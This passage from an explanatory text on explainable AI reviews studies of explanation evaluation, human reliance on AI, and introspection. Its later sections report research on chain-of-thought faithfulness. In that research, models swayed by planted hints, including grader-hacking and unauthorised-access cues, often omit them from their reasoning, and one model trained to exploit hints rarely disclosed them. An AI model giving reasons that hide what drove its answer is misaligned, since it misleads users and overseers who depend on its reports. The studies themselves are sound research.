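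The counterfactual version of the test can reveal what an explanation leaves out. The lender would have approved Ana if she had saved £6,000. She could work this out from a letter that gives the weights and the threshold, but not from one that says only that she would have got the loan with no missed payments. A reader who takes that to be the only way to get the loan will wrongly predict that the lender would still have refused her with the larger savings. A short contrastive explanation can therefore answer Ana's question and still do badly on this test.

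### Whether explanations made models easier to predict

Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student predicted what a model would output before seeing any explanations, and again for the same cases afterwards. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions from the students.

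Without explanations, the students predicted the film model correctly 63 per cent of the time and the income model 71 per cent of the time. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 points on the income model (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20) but by only one point on the film model. Explanations that compared a case with a similar typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant.

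Even these two results need to be replicated. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and on average one in 20 would pass the usual significance test by chance. In the forward test, the students studied the same examples twice, so practice may account for some of the gain. A control group that reread the examples without explanations would show whether it does.

In one of their cases, an explanation was too narrow to help with prediction. The model had classified a review as positive, and one method explained this by the single word "bittersweet". The researchers then changed several words, including that one, and asked students what the model would do. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited review. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only seven of 13 students correctly predicted that the model would change its answer.

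The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. These ratings did not reliably predict whether the students would then answer correctly. The combination of several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. A simulation test would therefore be a useful check on designs based partly on interviews, such as the one Meske and colleagues propose.

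### Understanding a model without using it well

Someone may be able to predict a model's output and still make poor decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three, each person had a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some people could see their model's weights. For ordinary apartments, all the models gave the same prices, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

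People were best at predicting the two-input model when they could see its weights. They were worst at predicting the eight-input model with visible weights, worse even than with the models whose weights were hidden. But they did not follow the two-input model with visible weights any more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. Their own price estimates would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price each time.

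Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct a bad prediction. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. In the third, everyone estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it mostly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

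Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They also considered whether people who could work out the model's price had fixated on it. In the fourth experiment, they no longer asked people to predict the model's price, but those who saw the weights and got no message still did worse. Distraction therefore seems the better explanation, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

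### Beating the better partner

Many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the system alone did better than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the system 75 per cent, and the system alone 87 per cent. Explanations that bring people closer to the system's accuracy achieve little if the system could make the decisions itself.

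Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

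People working with the system were more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent, while people who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent. People who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. For the reviews, explanations written by a person did not work significantly better than those produced by LIME.

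The explanations had little overall effect because they made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they did better even when it was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

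Later evidence is no more encouraging about explanations. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The tasks varied widely, so explanations may still help with some of them, but the average result is a reason not to expect a benefit by default.

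### Trials of contrastive explanations

Most of these explanations only gave reasons for the recommended answer, so they are a poor test of Miller's advice to explain by contrast. One condition in Bansal and colleagues' study came closer by highlighting the words that favoured the recommended answer in one colour and those that favoured the alternative in another. In a pilot study, people were less easily misled by these two-colour highlights than by highlights for the recommended answer alone. In the main study, accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks, and participants were less likely to call the two-colour highlights useful.

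Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive explanations more directly in 2021, using a system that advised on managing diabetes. Explanations that gave a contrasting rule slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but those that gave a contrasting example did not. Neither kind improved people's decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

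The choice of foil may matter here. In a 2025 experiment with 628 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ordinary explanations against ones that contrasted the system's choice with the one a person would probably have made. People who saw the contrastive explanations became better at making such decisions on their own, and were no less accurate while they had the system's help. This is the best support so far for Miller's view that an explanation should address what the listener has in mind. However, the experiment measured what people learned about the task, not about the model.

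People in Ahn and Alikhani's survey ranked explanations without having to use them, and these results add evidence from people who did use them. Contrast can help people learn, but the evidence that it helps them judge when to rely on a system is weak. Selection is harder to assess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a model with two visible inputs more easily than one with eight, but the smaller model used only those two inputs. An explanation that mentions two of a model's eight inputs is just as short, but it leaves out six that could change the output.

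### Automated scoring of descriptions

A neural network has far too many internal units for volunteers to test a description of each one. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to write and test descriptions of neurons in GPT-2. A model took passages that made a neuron active and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. Then a model given only the description and some text predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. The score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, but just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

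This is forward simulation with a language model in place of the volunteers, and a description can score highly and still be wrong about what a unit responds to. Suppose the lender's network has a unit that is active when an applicant has missed a payment, and that everyone who misses a payment also pays a late fee. The description "active for applicants who have paid a late fee" would get a perfect score on the lender's files, although the unit does not respond to fees. To find the mistake, someone would have to alter a file so that it recorded a missed payment and no fee.

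Even an accurate description of what activates a unit leaves out what the unit does, and the network's decisions might not depend on the unit. Activation patching, described earlier, is a better way to test whether they do. In 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues checked the OpenAI descriptions by testing them on new text and intervening on the neurons. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions suggested.

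Scores can also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 paper on automated scoring, attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. If so, a difference between two published scores may be weak evidence of which description is better.

*ALMANACS* (2023) automates the test for a whole language model. A second model is given the first model's answers to yes-or-no questions, along with explanations, and predicts its answers to new questions. *ALMANACS* points out that the explanations can improve these predictions even if they were produced without any information about the first model's internals. If a model is usually right, anything that helps someone find the right answer also helps them predict the model's answer. The new questions differ systematically from the earlier ones, so that the second model can't succeed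 just by interpolating between the answers it was given.

That makes it harder, but not impossible, for a false description to pass the test. Late fees and missed payments may go together among new applicants too, in which case the false description would still pass. Successful prediction supports a causal explanation most strongly when the test separates the supposed cause from whatever usually accompanies it. Counterfactual simulation can separate them if researchers choose changes that distinguish between rival explanations, but changing words at random might never do so.

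### Evidence for and against several answers

By 2023 Miller had concluded that explaining recommendations did little to improve decisions. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends you might ask for advice. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and only three chose Bluster. Yet most explainable AI takes Bluster's approach, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

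Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The user chooses which of the remaining options to examine and asks for the evidence for and against them. In his example, a doctor has to identify a skin lesion, and the system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

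This changes what the explanation is about. The doctor wants to know what is causing the patient's symptoms, whereas an ordinary explanation would tell her why the system diagnosed a carcinoma. Miller also now thinks that explaining why the system chose A rather than B tends to persuade people to accept A, because it gives no evidence against A or for B. He still wants explanations to contrast options, but these can be any options the user cares about.

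He supports this with research on how experts decide, including Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller intends the method for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He accepts that it will probably take more effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

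### How the evidence is calculated

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea into practice with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is

log [P(x ∣ h) / P(x ∣ not h)]

The weight is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. Suppose 40 per cent of borrowers who default had missed a payment earlier, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay. A missed payment is then four times as common among defaulters, so its weight in favour of default is the natural log of 4, about 1.4.

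The system combines features by adding their weights. Le and colleagues used a model that assumes the features are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If the lender's files also record the late fee that comes with every missed payment, adding the two weights counts the same fact twice, and the combined evidence for default comes out as 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The weights are also only associations, so they can't show whether waiving Ana's fees would prevent a default.

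### What trials of evaluative AI have found

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses by design. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome, so a lower score is better.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
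|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the evidence on it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices made the best judgements and took no longer to make them. They followed the model's mistakes much less often than people who saw a recommendation, but disagreed with the model slightly more often when it was right.

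Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the recommendation would lead to fewer misplaced agreements and disagreements overall once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people might well behave differently with a more accurate model. But a trial in which the model fails half the time favours any method that makes people less dependent on it.

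Evidence can mislead people, as a recommendation can. In a smaller follow-up, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw evidence on all three options chose medium, but the actual price was high.

A second trial found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. One group could click to see the evidence for and against. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people who had no AI and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the method made estimates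 worse. But people in this group took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those without AI, and only 63 per cent looked at both sides every time.

The two trials differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically. Kornowicz let people ask for it, as Miller had proposed, but also included a group that saw it automatically, and that group did not do significantly better than the others. His participants made only four estimates each, and his model was not much better than they were. Both trials used members of the public, whereas Miller had in mind experts who are accountable for the decision.

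*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier research in which some intensive-care and emergency doctors preferred a summary of the information to a risk score, because it would help them form and test their own hypotheses. That research did not measure whether their decisions improved.

A more recent experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), looked for effects that accuracy can hide. It analysed data from 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a text, either without AI or with one of four kinds of help, ranging from a bare recommendation to evidence with no recommendation. The researchers measured how well people could tell texts with the theme from texts without it, and separately how readily they said the theme was there. The conditions differed mainly in this readiness, or bias, and not in performance.

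Such a difference could matter a great deal to the lender's applicants. Two loan officers might each assess 100 people who would default and 100 who would repay. The first refuses 84 of the defaulters and 50 of the people who would repay, while the second refuses 50 and 16. Both make 134 correct decisions out of 200, but the first refuses 34 more people who would have repaid.

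## When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can produce explanations much like those Miller described. If someone asks why it recommended refusing Ana but approving Ben, it can name Ana's missed payment, leave out what the two have in common and answer a follow-up question. But a model trained on human writing could imitate a good explanation without reporting what produced its output. Psychologists had already raised a similar doubt about people's explanations of their own behavior.

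### People who explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers found the effect of position by accident while trying to influence the choices with smell, which didn't work.

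In another experiment they manipulated the cause by having students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight cues of this kind, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. These reasons were probably true for some of them, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

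Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing their own thinking. Their best evidence comes from students who read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups were wrong in the same way, which suggests they relied on a shared theory about upsetting details.

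People will even explain choices they didn't make. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes showed them the rejected face as if it were their choice, and participants gave reasons for preferring it.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more accurate self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between homes described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights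 was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at judging that person's weights, so the participants seem to have known something that observers could not work out from their behaviour.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because all nine attributes were sensible reasons for choosing a home, whereas hardly anyone would consider position a reason for preferring a pair of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson had also expected people to be accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible.

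*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study confuse a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that the last pair had felt the finest without knowing that its position made it feel that way. The feeling and the effect of position would both belong to the causal history of her choice, but she would be aware only of the feeling. The same ambiguity between a process and its causes affects research on language models.

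### Testing a model with a hint

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each file and recommends a decision, with reasons. It recommends refusing Ana. The lender then adds a line to her file saying that the branch manager expects an approval. The model now recommends approving her, and writes that her income is steady and her savings are adequate. If it never mentions the manager, its stated reasons omit the only change to her file.

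This is the usual test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer to the hinted one. Then they calculate:

disclosure rate = cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

The test only works if the hint changed the answer. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change from one run to the next without any hint. Researchers can reduce this problem by turning the randomness off or repeating the question.

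Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 while studying chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before giving its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased the models' answers by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or giving worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models shifted towards the biased answers but didn't mention the bias in their reasoning. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple causal diagram in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

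### How often models mention the hint

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's opinion that the answer is A |
| Consistency | A suggestion that the model has already answered A |
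| Visual pattern | A mark beside the hinted answer, as in the worked examples |
| Metadata | A data field that lists the answer as A |
| Grader hacking | Program code that accepts only A |
| Unethical information | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer |

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where they had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. The Anthropic team also found that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

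Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned consistency hints least often, at 35.5 per cent. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Three methods of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so part of the difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Readers therefore need the details of the test to interpret a disclosure rate.

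In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence but suppress it in their answers. The search may not support that conclusion, because it could also count a passage that mentions the professor only to disagree. Still, if the lender sends Ana only the final answer, she will probably learn less about the manager's influence than someone who reads the chain of thought.

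Results also depend on the model and the situation. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, though at relatively low rates. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and give a plausible argument each time.

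### How a model added 36 and 59

The hint test compares a model's reasoning with its input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared what a model wrote with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

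The researchers traced the computation through features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They found two parallel processes. One produced an estimate near 92. The other used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The model's account correctly described combining the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign that it had carried a 1.

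They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain from training data that mostly describes the school method, but training on the sums themselves produced a different method. Nisbett and Wilson's participants likewise seem to have reported what usually causes such a choice.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the memorised step by intervening on it. The feature for that step was active again when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When they replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit.

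A similar intervention could distinguish between the two accounts of 36 + 59. Suppose a researcher changed the last-digit step so that it gave 2 instead of 15. If the model carries the 1, it would now have nothing to carry and should answer 82. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 92, it should answer 92.

The evidence is limited because the researchers traced the features in a simplified copy of the model, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. One sum also can't show how often such descriptions are wrong, but it does show that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from different processes.

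### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that people should not assume a chain of thought explains a model's output. It found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI had treated chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of the evidence comes from hint tests, which confuse unfaithful reasoning with reasoning that is incomplete because no short text can mention everything that influenced an answer.

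They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed it. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, which suggests that the reasoning had influenced the answers even though it left out the hint.

They also used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Let x be the question without the hint, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and c′ the reasoning it writes when it sees the hint. If L is the hinted answer, a standard measure of the effect that passes through the reasoning is:

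P(L ∣ x, c′) − P(L ∣ x, c)

The question omits the hint in both terms, so only the reasoning differs. In Ana's case, the lender would attach the passage about her steady income and adequate savings to her original file, which lacks the line about the manager. If the model then recommends approval, the manager's influence can pass through that passage. Zaman and Srivastava found such effects even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

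This shows that reasoning can omit a hint and still help to produce the answer. But that doesn't make it a good answer to the question people usually ask, which is why the model gave one answer rather than another. Ana's income and savings were the same when the model recommended refusing her, so they can't explain why it approved her rather than refusing her again. Lipton's Difference Condition requires the explanation to mention the manager. A reader who relies on Grice's maxims would also assume that the model had left out nothing so important.

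Their argument from repeated attempts is weaker. They generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. With a professor's hint and 16 attempts, the estimate reached almost 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. They take the increase as evidence that single attempts are incomplete. But if a model mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Someone who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87 per cent of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for metadata and visual hints.

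### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model produces text piece by piece, and what it has already written becomes part of the input for what comes next. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its account of the sum after it had answered, so the account could not have helped cause the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can help cause it, for example when a model can't do a calculation in one step and may have to write down intermediate results and use them, much as a person does long division on paper.

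In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea by giving models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were simple, while others required work. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and a remark that the answer to the mathematics problem was the puzzle's solution plus 4. To identify the clues that required written reasoning, the researchers measured how well each model could use each clue without it.

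The researchers examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. They also had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others.

These figures depend on what counts as faithful. In one METR example, the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. This meets METR's looser standard because the reasoning includes every step from the clue to the answer. It fails the stricter standard because the model invented the dream to explain where the numbers came from. The looser standard is suited to detecting that a model has used a clue, but explaining why it answered 23 requires the stricter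 one. By that stricter standard, the models were not reliable even with complex clues.

METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often than usual. The results may not hold for newer models either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that people are less able to detect what the model is doing from its reasoning.

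### What models can report about themselves

A model's statements about itself could sometimes be accurate even when it doesn't write out its reasoning first. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it more likely to reply that it can't answer. These features seem to be active by default, and the researchers propose that features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so the default features stay active and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. This statement about its own knowledge therefore seems to depend on an internal signal of familiarity.

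In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported a more direct test. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, though it rarely reported an injected thought when there was none. Because Lindsey set the internal state himself, a correct report is good evidence that the state caused the report. But recognising an injected concept is much simpler than explaining a decision.

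Another 2025 study, by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues, resembles Morris's experiment with homes. The researchers trained language models to make choices using randomly set weights on different attributes, then asked the models to report the weights. The reports were moderately accurate, and further training improved them. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge of what people value. The study suggests that models can have some access to what drives their choices, but it doesn't show that they use this access when someone asks for an ordinary explanation.

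### What a stated reason has to pass

The right test for a stated reason depends on what kind of claim it is. If the language model refuses Ana and gives her missed payment as the reason, the lender can remove the missed payment from her file, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the model now approves her, the missed payment made a difference. If it still refuses her, that counts against the stated reason but does not disprove it, because her income may also have been enough for a refusal, as Cara's was. The lender can check this by raising the income in Ana's file and running the model with and without the missed payment.

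The lender should also change things the model did not mention, such as the line about the manager. If that changes the decision, the explanation has left out a cause, even if everything in it is true.

To test a claim about how the model reached its answer, someone has to change the step the claim describes. If the step is in the written reasoning, the lender can edit it and let the model continue from the edited text. For example, if the reasoning about Ana included a calculated score of 20, changing it to 40 should change the recommendation. If the step is internal, like carrying the 1, researchers have to alter the model's activations, for example by activation patching.

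A stated reason can pass these tests even if the model only guessed it from what usually matters in loan decisions. If the model correctly explains why Ana was refused, she may not care how it arrived at the explanation. But a model that guesses will tend to give the wrong reason when nobody would expect the real cause, and those are the cases in which the lender most needs an explanation. The tests should therefore also change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the facts in her file.
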